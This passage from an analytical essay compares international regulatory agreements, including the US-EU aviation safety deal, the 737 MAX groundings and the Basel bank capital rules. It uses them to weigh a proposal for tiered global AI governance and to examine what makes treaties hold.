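The US-EU aviation safety agreement took effect on 1 May 2011. *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Union*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes it as formalising trust that the two sides had built over years. EASA's relationship with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began with checks. The FAA audited EASA in January 2005, returned a year later, and followed some European certification projects as they happened.

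When Boeing designs an aircraft, the FAA certifies it and EASA validates it. For an Airbus, the roles are reversed. The validating authority concentrates on matters such as new technology or differences between the two sets of rules, and does not repeat all the work. The FAA's *Annex 1 of the U.S.-EU Safety Agreement* also requires the authorities to share information that affects a design and allows them to certify an aircraft jointly. The two authorities have since planned to accept some approvals without further technical review, depending on the risk.

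Both sides kept their freedom to refuse. According to the European Parliament's *EC/USA agreement*, the agreement provides for consultations, dispute resolution and safeguard measures, and allows the parties to end one annex without ending the rest. A dispute over aircraft designs therefore need not disrupt the separate arrangements for repair workshops.

### The subsidy dispute

In 2004 the United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that European governments were illegally subsidising Airbus. The EU filed its own complaint about Boeing the following year. In May 2011, the month the safety agreement took effect, the WTO's appeals body confirmed that the EU and four of its members had given Airbus more than $18 billion in subsidised financing, according to *U.S. Wins $7.5 Billion Award in Airbus Subsidies Case* (2019). That account comes from the US trade representative's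 office, which was a party to the case. The WTO also ruled against a Washington State tax break for Boeing.

WTO arbitrators then decided how much trade each side could tax in retaliation. The EU could tax $3,993,212,564 of US trade a year, according to Agence Europe's *Airbus Boeing dispute EU allowed to sanction US for 4 billion*. Most of the other numbers below come from EUbusiness' *EU, US move to end Boeing-Airbus trade dispute* (2021).

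| | United States (over Airbus) | EU (over Boeing) |
|---|---|---|
| Trade it could tax each year | $7.5 billion | $4 billion |
| Tariffs began | October 2019 | November 2020 |
| Tariff on aircraft | 10 percent, later 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Tariff on other goods | 25 percent | 25 percent |
| Duties importers paid | $2.2 billion | $1.1 billion |

Both sides put tariffs mostly on products unrelated to aviation. The American list included wine and cheese, and the European one included tractors, handbags and nuts. The United States could have charged 100 percent on the goods it chose, but it used much lower rates.

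The safety officials kept working together throughout. The revision history in EASA (2025) shows that the two sides amended the annexes five times between June 2011 and December 2013. One amendment reduced the fees EASA charged to validate American designs, which made it cheaper for Boeing to enter the European market while Europe was suing the United States over Boeing's subsidies.

In June 2021 the two governments suspended the tariffs for five years. Each side intended to finance its manufacturer only on market terms, and the two would work together against state support for aircraft makers in "non-market economies", chiefly China (USTR, 2021). In July 2026 the EU extended its suspension without an end date because the United States had not brought back its own tariffs. Wheat and beet pulp pellets would stay free of the extra duties, according to Gafta's *EU-US Boeing Airbus dispute*,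 a notice for grain traders.

The truce is now under strain. In June 2026 the EU's investment bank announced a record €3 billion loan to Airbus for research. The Federal Register's *Suspension of Action* (2021), which lifted the American tariffs, allowed the US to restore them if Airbus received new financing that was not on market terms. In October Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, complained that he had received no details of the loan. The EU replied that the loan complied with the 2021 deal and was not for a specific new aircraft, according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026). The threat is about tariffs, and neither side has proposed to stop recognising the other's certificates.

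### The 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated it soon afterwards. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one step from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but some of the FAA engineers assessing the aircraft did not know about the change. The FAA had also delegated much of the assessment to Boeing's own employees.

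On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a false sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

Aviation authorities had usually followed the lead of the authority that first certified a design. But China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, while the FAA was still calling it airworthy.

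| Authority | Grounded the 737 MAX | Cleared it to fly again |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 |
| EU | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

Chinese airlines operated about a quarter of the aircraft in service and bore much of the cost of the grounding, and dozens of other countries also grounded the aircraft within two days. Both facts count against reading China's decision as retaliation, although it was in a trade war with the United States at the time.

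EASA then refused to rely on the FAA's approval of the repaired aircraft. It examined the whole flight control system, not only MCAS, and in September 2020 its own pilots flew the aircraft in Vancouver. It cleared the aircraft ten weeks after the FAA did. Unlike the FAA, EASA allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning that shakes the control column, and temporarily barred them from using the autopilot in certain high-precision landings.

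China took far longer. It published its required changes in December 2021, but no Chinese airline carried passengers on the aircraft until January 2023, and Boeing delivered no new ones to Chinese airlines until January 2024. The pandemic had cut Chinese air travel and relations with Washington were poor, so safety may not have been the main reason for the delay. Because an authority can nearly always find another technical question to ask, outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

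The agreement between the United States and the EU stayed in force, and EASA went on accepting FAA approvals for other products, but it trusted American work on critical systems less. EASA's head, Patrick Ky, promised more independent review of American projects, and the agency examined Boeing's next large jet, the 777X, more closely. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and tightens the FAA's supervision of company employees who do certification work. Mutual recognition became slower and more expensive for Boeing.

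### Certificates and trade disputes

The C919, made by the state-owned company Comac, is China's challenger to Boeing and Airbus. China's aviation authority certified it in September 2022, and EASA is reviewing it under a safety agreement between the EU and China that took effect in 2020, according to AvioRadar's *EASA certification for China’s C919 still 3-6 years away*. The review matters because most countries want their airlines to fly models that a major regulator has approved, as Business Recorder explains. Comac had hoped for European approval in 2025, but in April of that year EASA's executive director, Florian Guillermet, said it would take three to six years.

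By July 2026 European pilots were finishing their test flights of China's C919 jet. They had found "no major hardware risks", but approval still had no date, according to unnamed sources cited by Chen (2026) in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*. That month, an executive at the owner of Malaysia Airlines said Western certification would give the C919 more opportunities (Chen (2026), in *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred*).

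Each year of delay in Europe's review of the C919 helps Airbus, but that does not make the review protectionist. The C919 is the first Chinese jet of its size to seek European approval, and the FAA audited EASA before relying on it. China's own regulator took more than five years after the first flight to certify the jet. Beijing may still be treating the review as a trade matter. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reports that slow European approval is said to be why Airbus deliveries in China were running late.

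Comac has started selling its jets in markets that accept them without Western approval. By November 2026, they had flown commercially to 12 countries outside mainland China (Wu, 2026, *Beyond Western Validation*). However, the foreign airlines flying them are all in Southeast Asia and use the smaller C909, while Gulf airlines still place their large orders with Airbus and Boeing.

The C919 also depends on Western engines, made by a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. In late May 2025, during a dispute over Chinese exports of rare earths, the US government suspended licences to ship engine technology to Comac. It restored them about five weeks later, after the two countries reached a trade deal. The suspension was an export control, not a safety decision. Comac cannot quickly switch to a Chinese engine, because the aircraft would need new approval with a different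 engine.

The clearest use of certification as a trade weapon came on 29 January 2026, when President Trump announced that he was "decertifying" Bombardier's Global Express business jets and all other aircraft made in Canada until Canada certified several jets made by Gulfstream, an American rival. He also threatened a 50 percent tariff on Canadian aircraft, according to *Trump says US decertifying Bombardier Global Express until Canada certifies Gulfstream* (2026). Travel Tomorrow reported that a White House official later said the threat covered only future deliveries. John Gradek, an aviation expert at McGill University, said it was legal for Canada to review aircraft on their merits.

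Canada's transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, said that he did not interfere in certification (Bloomberg, *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat*, 2026). But his department certified the Gulfstream G500 and G600 on 15 February (Morrison, *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G500 and G600 jets*, 2026). Eight days later it certified the larger G700 and G800, which let the White House claim a win (Bloomberg, *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats*, 2026). The United States did not carry out its threat.

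The two larger jets still had an open safety question. The FAA had certified them conditionally in 2024 and given Gulfstream until the end of 2026 to prove that their fuel systems work properly in icy conditions, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Canada approves latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat*. Canada accepted a risk that the United States had already accepted, so the loss of safety was probably small, but the timing suggests that the tariff threat worked. This was a mild case of crowding out, and it gives other authorities reason to wonder whether engineers or ministers made the decision.

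### Why the system held

By the definition used here, the agreement between the United States and the EU has held. One reason is that neither side could win a dispute over certificates. Airbus employs 135,000 people in Europe but earns only about a third of its revenue there (Rogelberg, *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*, 2026). Its jets contain many American parts, while Boeing needs European customers and suppliers. Airlines on both sides order aircraft years ahead and cannot easily replace them. Even governments that favor tariffs have been careful with aircraft. In July 2026, Trump held off on new tariffs on imported commercial aircraft after an investigation (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. holds off new tariffs on commercial aircraft imports*, 2026). The European Commission's *The EU-US trade deal* lists aircraft among the goods that pay little or no tariff.

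The risk of an accident also gives aviation authorities a reason to be strict. Nobody can hide the crash of an airliner, and the Chicago Convention requires the country where it happens to investigate, whereas a dangerous flaw in an AI model may never show itself so plainly. An authority that goes easy on its own manufacturer risks public disgrace, and the manufacturer risks losing far more than it gained. The 737 MAX grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion. But crashes reveal lax approvals late, if at all. The flaw in MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight control function, went unnoticed for almost 20 months after certification, and a lax approval that never causes a crash may never come to light.

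The third reason is that an authority can withdraw its trust from one product and later restore it. In the repeated game described earlier, a single discovery ends cooperation for good. EASA instead stopped trusting the FAA on one aircraft, did its own checks, and kept the rest of the agreement. That response did Europe little harm, so it was credible, and it gave the FAA a reason to improve. Carrying out Trump's threat against every Canadian aircraft would have hurt American airlines that fly them, and the White House narrowed it.

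This protection is weaker for China. Western airlines do not need the C919, so EASA loses little by reviewing it slowly, and the FAA has not validated it. Beijing's best leverage is its own airlines' demand for foreign jets, but delaying Airbus deliveries makes those airlines wait for aircraft they want.

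## Bank capital rules

Banks also compete for foreign business under the supervision of their own governments. Since 1988, supervisors from the main economies have set common minimum standards for bank capital through a committee in Basel, Switzerland. The standards have no legal force, yet nearly every country with international banks adopted the first set. Adoption of the newest set has gone less well, and some governments openly cite competition with foreign banks as a reason to delay or soften it.

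### Why a strict rule can send business abroad

A bank lends mostly other people's money, such as customers' deposits. Capital is the part of the bank's funding that belongs to its owners, chiefly what shareholders paid in and the profits the bank kept. Losses reduce capital first. A bank with $100 million of loans, $92 million of deposits and $8 million of capital can lose $8 million and still repay its depositors in full.

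Capital costs a bank more than deposits do, because shareholders take more risk and expect a higher return. If shareholders want 15 percent a year and depositors accept 5 percent, a bank that must fund 8 percent of a loan with capital pays 0.08 × 15 + 0.92 × 5 = 5.8 percent for the money. A foreign rival that needs only 4 percent capital pays 5.4 percent. On a loan of $100 million the difference is $400,000 a year, enough for a large company to take its business to the rival. The example probably exaggerates the difference, since shareholders in a safer bank should accept a lower return, but bankers and many officials believe the effect is large.

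A country that raises its capital requirement alone gets safer banks but may lose business. It also remains exposed to weak foreign banks, because a bank's failure can spread to banks in other countries that lent to it. The political scientist Ethan Kapstein called this the regulator's dilemma.

### The 1988 accord

Central bank governors founded the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany shook currency markets. In the early 1980s several Latin American governments could not repay their loans. The Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee* recounts that the Committee's members worried that the main international banks were losing capital as their risks were growing.

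American politics made capital rules urgent in 1983, when the Reagan administration asked Congress for more money for the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the debtor countries. Many members saw this as a rescue for the banks that had lent to those countries. Congress approved the money but also told regulators to set minimum capital levels and to encourage other governments to do the same. American banks complained that stricter rules would help Japanese banks, which operated with less capital and won more than a third of international lending in the 1980s. British officials also worried that stricter rules would put London at a disadvantage.

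The committee's members could not agree on what counted as capital, so in January 1987 the United States and Britain announced their own common standard. Foreign banks needed to operate in New York and London, so other governments faced a rule that they had not helped write and that might apply to their banks. Japan reached an agreement with the two countries later that year, the committee published a joint draft in December, and the governors approved the accord in July 1988.

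The accord required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. A loan to a company counted in full, a home mortgage counted at half its value, and lending to a rich country's government did not count at all. A bank with $100 million of mortgages therefore needed $4 million of capital. Japan won a concession that let its banks count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on shares they owned as capital.

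### A shared problem or a cost for Japan

Kapstein saw the accord mainly as a solution to the regulator's dilemma. Supervisors had come to a common understanding of what made banks unsafe, and a joint standard let each of them act without putting its own banks at a disadvantage. He did not deny that American and British pressure sped up the agreement.

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue instead that politicians sometimes propose international institutions to solve political problems at home, and design them to shift costs onto foreigners. Congress wanted to look tough on banks, and U.S. banks did not want to lose business. An international rule could satisfy both because much of the cost would fall on Japanese banks. On this account, Japan's signature is not evidence that it gained. They stress that agreement came only after the United States had used its financial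 market power to make it impossible to keep the status quo.

The sequence of events favours Oatley and Nabors's account, since years of discussing a shared danger had not produced a standard and the threat produced one within months. If the aim was to burden Japan, it did not work at first. The economist John Wagster later found that shareholders in Japanese banks gained about $32 billion while the accord was taking shape. Tokyo share prices were booming, which made Japan's concession very valuable. The burden came after 1989, when share prices collapsed and Japanese banks had to find capital elsewhere.

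Both accounts count against a simple version of the crowding-out claim. American banks' fear of foreign rivals led their government to press other countries to adopt the rule instead of dropping it at home.

### Extra capital for the largest banks

After the 2008 crisis, in which governments rescued several banks because their collapse would have brought down others, the Basel Committee wrote an additional rule for "global systemically important banks". The committee scores each large bank on five characteristics, which have equal weight:

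- size
- interconnectedness, meaning how much it lends to and borrows from other financial firms
- substitutability, meaning how hard it would be to replace the services it provides, such as payments
- complexity
- activity across borders

A bank's score for each characteristic is its share of the total for the world's largest banks. A bank with 4 percent of the total size, 3 percent of interconnectedness, 5 percent of the hard-to-replace services, 2 percent of complexity and 1 percent of cross-border activity averages 3 percent, or 300 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Supervisors can adjust the result if they think the numbers are misleading.

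| Score in basis points | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130 to 229 | 1.0% |
| 230 to 329 | 1.5% |
| 330 to 429 | 2.0% |
| 430 to 529 | 2.5% |
| 530 to 629 | 3.5% |

If the bank in the example had risk-weighted assets of $1 trillion, it would need another $15 billion of shareholders' equity. The top level has been empty, which discourages the biggest banks from growing into it. Systemically important banks must also accept closer supervision and plan how authorities could wind them up without a rescue. The November 2025 list had 29 such banks.

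### What makes countries comply

Members of the Basel Committee promise in its charter to apply the standards fully to their international banks. The charter is not a treaty, and the committee has no power to punish anyone.

The strongest pressure comes from countries where foreign banks want to do business. A foreign bank needs permission to open a branch in New York, and since 1991 American law has required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to consider whether the bank's home country supervises its whole business. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, likewise said in March 2026 that adopting the latest standards would ensure that foreign regulators saw American banks as subject to "sufficiently strong standards" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Open Board Meeting*, 2026). Lenders and credit-rating agencies also compare banks' capital ratios, so a bank with a low ratio may pay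 more to borrow.

The committee also organises peer reviews. Between 2012 and 2016 reviewers examined every member's rules on risk-based capital, and many governments corrected their rules during the reviews. But in 2014 the reviewers rated the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades. The EU kept several of the rules they had criticised, and no country restricted EU banks in response.

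### The erosion of the final Basel III rules

Basel III is the set of standards the committee wrote after the 2008 crisis and finished in December 2017. The final part limits how far banks can use their own risk models to reduce their required capital, and revises the rules for losses from trading and from events such as fraud. Members postponed its start from January 2022 to January 2023 because of the pandemic.

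American regulators made their first full proposal in July 2023, and banks campaigned hard against it. Bloomberg's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* reports that critics said it would make loans more expensive and weaken American banks against international rivals. In September 2024 Barr, then in charge of supervision, outlined a milder version. His successor, Michelle Bowman, presented a third in March 2026.

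| American plan | Estimated change in capital requirements |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | +16% for the banks affected, +19% for the largest |
| September 2024 | +9% for systemically important banks |
| March 2026 | −2.4% for the largest banks, or −4.8% with changes to stress tests |

The 19 percent figure comes from Roland (2026), in *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*. The other estimates for 2023 and 2024 come from EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. In stress tests, the Federal Reserve estimates what each bank would lose in a severe recession, and it uses the results to help set the bank's capital requirement.

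On their own, the Basel rules in the 2026 plan would slightly raise the largest banks' requirements. The plan's overall cut comes from changes to the stress tests and to the extra capital for systemically important banks, which would lower those banks' requirements by 3.8 percent. The United States calculates this extra capital in two ways and applies the higher result. One is the international method, which compares banks with each other. The other uses fixed coefficients, so a bank's score rises with inflation and economic growth even if its relative size stays the same. Bowman (2026) notes in *Capital Rules for the Real Economy* that the Federal Reserve promised in 2015 to review the coefficients regularly but never completed a review. The 2026 plan would link them to economic growth.

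Barr accepted that the surcharge needed refining but called the cut unjustified. He and the Federal Reserve's staff disagreed about basic measurements. Banks' reliance on short-term borrowing, which can vanish in a panic, had a weight of about 30 percent in the surcharge, rather than the 20 percent the board had intended. Staff proposed to correct the weight. Barr thought the higher weight showed that the danger was bigger than the board had believed. He pointed out that such borrowing had grown from 30 to 40 percent of risk-weighted assets between 2016 and 2024. Staff answered that it had stayed at about 20 percent of total assets, which can also be true because the two figures use different measures of assets.

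Barr also counted more than 20 material points on which the plan was weaker than the Basel text. For example, the Basel text uses a simple formula to set a minimum capital requirement for trading losses that banks' own models cannot go below. The American plan would use the formula's result as a maximum. He feared "a race to the bottom on standards". Bowman, who spoke before him, had argued that the most significant departure makes the American plan stricter, because it would ban banks' own models for credit risk. She said that if the committee demanded "blind adherence", she would question whether the United States should take part in it. Barr was the only governor to oppose publishing the plan for comment. On 1 December Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve expected to finish the rules shortly, but gave no date.

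Regulators in Britain and the EU were meanwhile watching what the United States did. In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's bank supervisor, postponed the rules until 2027, citing uncertainty about the American timetable and "competitiveness and growth considerations". Zawya reports that Sam Woods, the Bank of England's deputy governor, had warned earlier that month against a "race to the bottom". Britain published its final rules a year later. They take effect on 1 January 2027, except that banks' use of their own models for trading risk starts in 2028, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026).

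The EU applied most of the package in January 2025, two years after the agreed date, but twice postponed the trading rules by a year because other jurisdictions were not making progress. Its law allowed no further delay. In June 2026 the European Commission instead adopted a multiplier that, unless Parliament or the Council objected, would offset the increase in capital for the hardest-hit banks for three years from January 2027. The Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* describes this as safeguarding "EU banks' competitiveness". Japan, Canada, Switzerland, Australia, Brazil and South Africa have adopted the package, according to ORX, an association of financial firms, though Canada has put off tightening its limit on banks' own models.

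Britain and the EU both postponed safety rules they had agreed to and gave competitiveness as a reason. These delays are clear cases of crowding out. Poor verification cannot explain them, because governments publish their rules and large banks publish their capital ratios every quarter. Each side could see what the others were doing and relaxed its own rules in response.

The American case is less clear. The March plan would cut requirements for small banks by 7.8 percent, far more than for the largest, and small banks rarely compete abroad. Bowman and her colleagues mostly argued that high requirements were making credit expensive and pushing mortgage lending to companies outside bank regulation. The damage so far is also limited. The staff estimate a total reduction of about $117 billion, out of more than $2 trillion of capital, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals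 to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) says that capital would remain well above its pre-crisis level. The 8 percent minimum of 1988 is still in force.

### Governing AI like the largest banks

In a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher proposes a three-layer approach to AI modeled on the rules for systemically important banks. He argues that governments kept control of their own banks and agreed on extra rules only for those whose failure would endanger everyone.

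The narrowest tier would be binding. It would cover loss of control of the most capable models and the use of AI for biological attacks, cyberattacks or military harm. It would apply only to models above a threshold that combines compute with demonstrated capability, with the same duties for American, Chinese, European and open models. Below this tier, governments would cooperate voluntarily on test methods, incident reports, model documentation and mutual recognition of each other's assessments. Everything else, including rules on content, data, public purchasing and industrial policy, would stay national.

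Stauffacher would negotiate the binding duties together with access to AI for poorer states, as the nuclear treaty paired its duties with access to peaceful technology. He wants development banks to help countries adapt open models to their own languages and public services, and to fund shared computing centres. He also wants the banks to treat open models such as Apertus, which two Swiss universities built, as public infrastructure. He concedes that many developing countries think the nuclear powers never kept their side of the bargain, and says that access to AI must be funded and come early to be credible.

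The banking precedent supports the voluntary layer of this plan better than the binding one. No treaty obliges a country to impose the surcharge on its largest banks, so the precedent is not evidence that rivals would accept a binding rule for their most important companies. Keeping the rule narrow did not protect it either. The surcharge applies to only a few dozen banks, but it is the part of the American framework that regulators now propose to cut most directly. The leading companies in an industry face the most foreign competition and have the most influence at home, and the same would be true of frontier AI developers.

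Supervisors applied common minimums to all international banks for more than 20 years before they added a tier for the largest, and by then they had shared definitions of capital and risk. AI has no equivalent definitions yet. This history differs from Stauffacher's account, in which the world "identified the systemic tier and governed just that". Stauffacher recommends starting on common test methods without waiting for a treaty, and the banking record suggests that a binding core would depend on them.

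Foreign regulators also have less leverage over AI developers than over banks. A bank that serves multinational companies has to operate in New York and London, where foreign supervisors can inspect it, restrict it or expel it. AI developers want foreign customers too, and the EU can withdraw a model from its market. But a developer can train a model and use it internally, or sell it only at home, without any foreign authority's permission. A government that wants a model for its armed forces needs no foreign customers. The pressure that brought Japan into the Basel accord would therefore affect a company such as OpenAI only through the models it sells abroad, and would barely affect a state's own programme.

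Basel had no counterpart to the access bargain; its reward for complying was business in rich markets. Stauffacher's reliance on open models makes his promise easier to believe, because nobody can switch off a model that a country has already downloaded. But a government also could not recall an open model that later proved dangerous, so his plan works only if the models offered as public goods stay safely below the level at which the binding duties begin.

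## What separated the agreements that held from those that failed

In all seven cases described so far, governments negotiated while their companies competed for the same customers. Four of the agreements have held, two failed, and the bank capital rules have held in part. In the table, "cost" means cost relative to what the parties expected to gain.

| | Did it hold? | Key producers | Cost of complying | Detection lag | Penalty for staying out | Payments or access for weaker states | Protection of trade secrets | Leading firms |
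|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (1987) | Yes | A few chemical companies | Low | Over 5 years for illegal CFC-11 | Trade ban | Multilateral Fund | Not an issue | DuPont in favour from 1986, ICI by 1990 |
| Climate (Kyoto, 1997) | No | Almost every industry | High | Short; Canada missed its target openly | None | Credits for cuts in poor countries | Not an issue | Many American firms against |
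| Chemical weapons (1993) | Yes, despite attacks by two parties | Thousands of plants | Low for firms | About 30 years between visits to ordinary plants | Trade restrictions | Little | Detailed rules | American association in favour |
| Biological protocol (2001 draft) | No, never adopted | Many drug firms and laboratories | Low in money, but firms feared for secrets | Unknown | None | In dispute | Host would control access | American drug firms against random visits |
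| Nuclear (1970) | Yes, with one withdrawal | Seven supplier states in 1975 | Low for sellers, high for states that wanted a bomb | Goal of 1 month to 1 year; far longer for Iraq's hidden work | Loss of suppliers, except for India | Peaceful technology | Detailed rules | Wary until the rules on secrets |
| Aviation (US–EU, 2011) | Yes | Two | Low | Almost 20 months for the 737 MAX | Duplicate reviews | None | Regulators see designs, rivals do not | Both gain |
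| Banking (1988 onwards) | In part | 29 largest banks | Moderate | About three months | Restricted access to New York and London | None | Supervisors see the books, rivals do not | American banks wanted rivals bound in 1988, fought stricter rules in 2023 |

### Which factors track success

Economic rivalry was present in every case, so it cannot by itself explain why some agreements failed. DuPont and ICI competed as directly as any two energy companies, yet the ozone treaty held and the Kyoto Protocol did not. Agreements held when rivalry gave companies a reason to want the rule, as when a firm expected to comply anyway and wanted its competitors bound too.

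Support from leading firms therefore correlates well with an agreement's success. Falkner (2005) treats business interests that favour regulation as a key ingredient of the ozone treaty. Before that support existed, European companies strongly influenced their governments. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* coming across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. In banking, the American government softened stricter rules after the country's largest firms turned against them.

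Both agreements that failed also lacked a penalty for staying out, as Barrett's theory would predict, while the other five had some form of one. The Basel bank rules show the limits of such penalties. A country that ignored the rules risked its banks' access to New York and London, but that threat weakened considerably when American and British regulators delayed the final rules. The trade restrictions in the ozone and chemical treaties, by contrast, threatened American exporters too.

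The agreements that held also didn't make any leading state give up an advantage it still badly wanted. American producers expected to do well selling CFC substitutes, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. Baruch's plan failed, and it would have ended both the American nuclear monopoly and the Soviet bomb project. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to an exception, since the United States and Russia destroyed huge stockpiles, but those weapons were worth less to states that also had nuclear ones.

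The number of producers fits loosely. Agreements with few producers mostly held, but the chemical convention covers thousands of plants and held as well.

How quickly violations were detected did not predict which agreements held. Governments could see each other's bank rules and Kyoto emissions within months or a few years, yet those agreements did worst. The ozone treaty survived even though the CFC-11 violation went unnoticed for more than five years. This fits the repeated-game model, in which a detection lag matters only to a state that gains from cheating and would lose from being caught. Beijing gained little from the illegal CFC-11, while Canada expected no punishment under Kyoto and had no reason to hide its emissions. Slow detection was dangerous when a government badly wanted to cheat, as Iraq did.

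Being able to measure compliance may still help governments reach a deal. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on proposals to cool the planet with reflective particles, credits much of the ozone treaty's success to limiting the production and consumption of particular chemicals, which governments could measure, rather than setting a target for the thickness of the ozone layer.

Payments do not separate the agreements that held from those that failed either. Kyoto channelled money to poor countries and failed, while the aviation and banking agreements held without such payments. Payments matter when an agreement needs a state that has little reason of its own to join, as the ozone treaty needed India. Protecting trade secrets was probably necessary wherever inspectors entered factories, but the draft biological weapons protocol also offered that protection and still failed.

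### How much seven cases can prove

The perfect fit of the penalty column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the table has only two clear failures and seven factors that might explain them. A factor missing from exactly two of the seven cases at random has a 1 in 21 chance of matching both failures. With seven such factors, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one would match by luck is 1 − (20/21)^7, or about 29 percent.

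The factors are not independent, either. When a rule costs little, firms support it, and governments that expect to comply will more readily accept a penalty. Low cost could therefore explain the other two patterns, and seven cases are too few to separate the three factors. Some classifications are also matters of judgement. For example, the 1972 ban on biological weapons still has legal force, and counting it as an agreement that held would leave one failure fewer.

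The cases are also famous, and writers on AI draw on the same few precedents. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and export controls. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that other scholars borrow from the aviation agency ICAO, financial standard-setters and arms control treaties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical treaties the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. Talks that never began leave no treaty to study, so a list of well-known agreements probably makes success look more common than it is.

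### Evidence from 224 studies

A larger sample gives a gloomier picture. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a 2022 review they published with colleagues in *PNAS*. They collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties involving more than two countries. A member of the team told *Nautilus* magazine that only about 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties, reported enough detail for the researchers to combine their results.

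Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. The UN convention on children's rights was associated with an increase in child labour, possibly because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade agreement, was associated with a fall in child labour.

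Outside trade and finance, the only design choice linked to better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no such link. Smaller negotiating forums also seemed to do better, perhaps because reaching consensus among many countries weakens the text. Treaties from economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not.

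These findings agree with the table on penalties and detection, but they have weaknesses too. The team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its standard error, so that it could compare unlike outcomes. A treaty can score well because it changed a great deal or because researchers measured a small change precisely. Poirier and Hoffman concede that many treaties may simply lack rigorous studies. Averages also hide exceptions such as the ozone treaty, which belongs to a group that shows no effect.

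Trade treaties have a natural advantage in enforcement. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that trade partners exchange concessions, so a partner harmed by a violation has a direct interest in enforcing the deal. In disarmament, every state has an interest in each promise, which makes independent inspection more important. The ozone and chemical treaties restricted trade with non-members, a remedy borrowed from trade agreements. If that is why they worked, the gap between trade and other fields depends partly on how treaties are designed.

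### Do states comply because treaties ask little?

Scholars have long disagreed about enforcement. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states generally tend to keep their treaty promises. They treat this as a working assumption because they think nobody can measure the general level of compliance. For example, they ask how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

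Chayes and Chayes give practical reasons for the assumption. Officials don't have time to recalculate the value of every treaty each day, so they follow the existing rule. Negotiation produces a text that roughly fits the parties' interests. Governments also feel bound by law, or they would not spend years arguing over wording. Chayes and Chayes think states usually break rules because the language is vague, they lack administrative capacity or circumstances have changed. They recommend consultation, technical help and more openness, since sanctions are costly and rarely work.

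In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom reply that high compliance may only mean that governments choose easy treaties. They compare this to school orchestras that cut rehearsals but play no more wrong notes than others because they have switched to simpler music. A school board member who only counted wrong notes would wrongly conclude that rehearsals are useless.

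A treaty's depth can be measured by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In one worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, and each values the next period at 95 percent of the present one. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent tariff cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent. Deeper treaties give states more reason to cheat, so they need harsher punishment.

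The historical evidence from Downs and colleagues is mixed but favours their argument. The SALT II arms treaty allowed American and Soviet nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent, roughly as both sides had planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious and had many violations. A Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers exceeded their limit. Under GATT, the losing side could block a ruling against it. As trade rules deepened in the 1990s, governments made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objected. The START treaty made deep nuclear cuts without formal enforcement, but Downs and colleagues point out that the Soviet political system was disappearing at the time.

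They also considered the ozone treaty shallow, since most cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification. That was a fair description of the first years and of rich countries. But the parties needed the trade ban and the fund to secure the later cuts in developing countries, which supports the view that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

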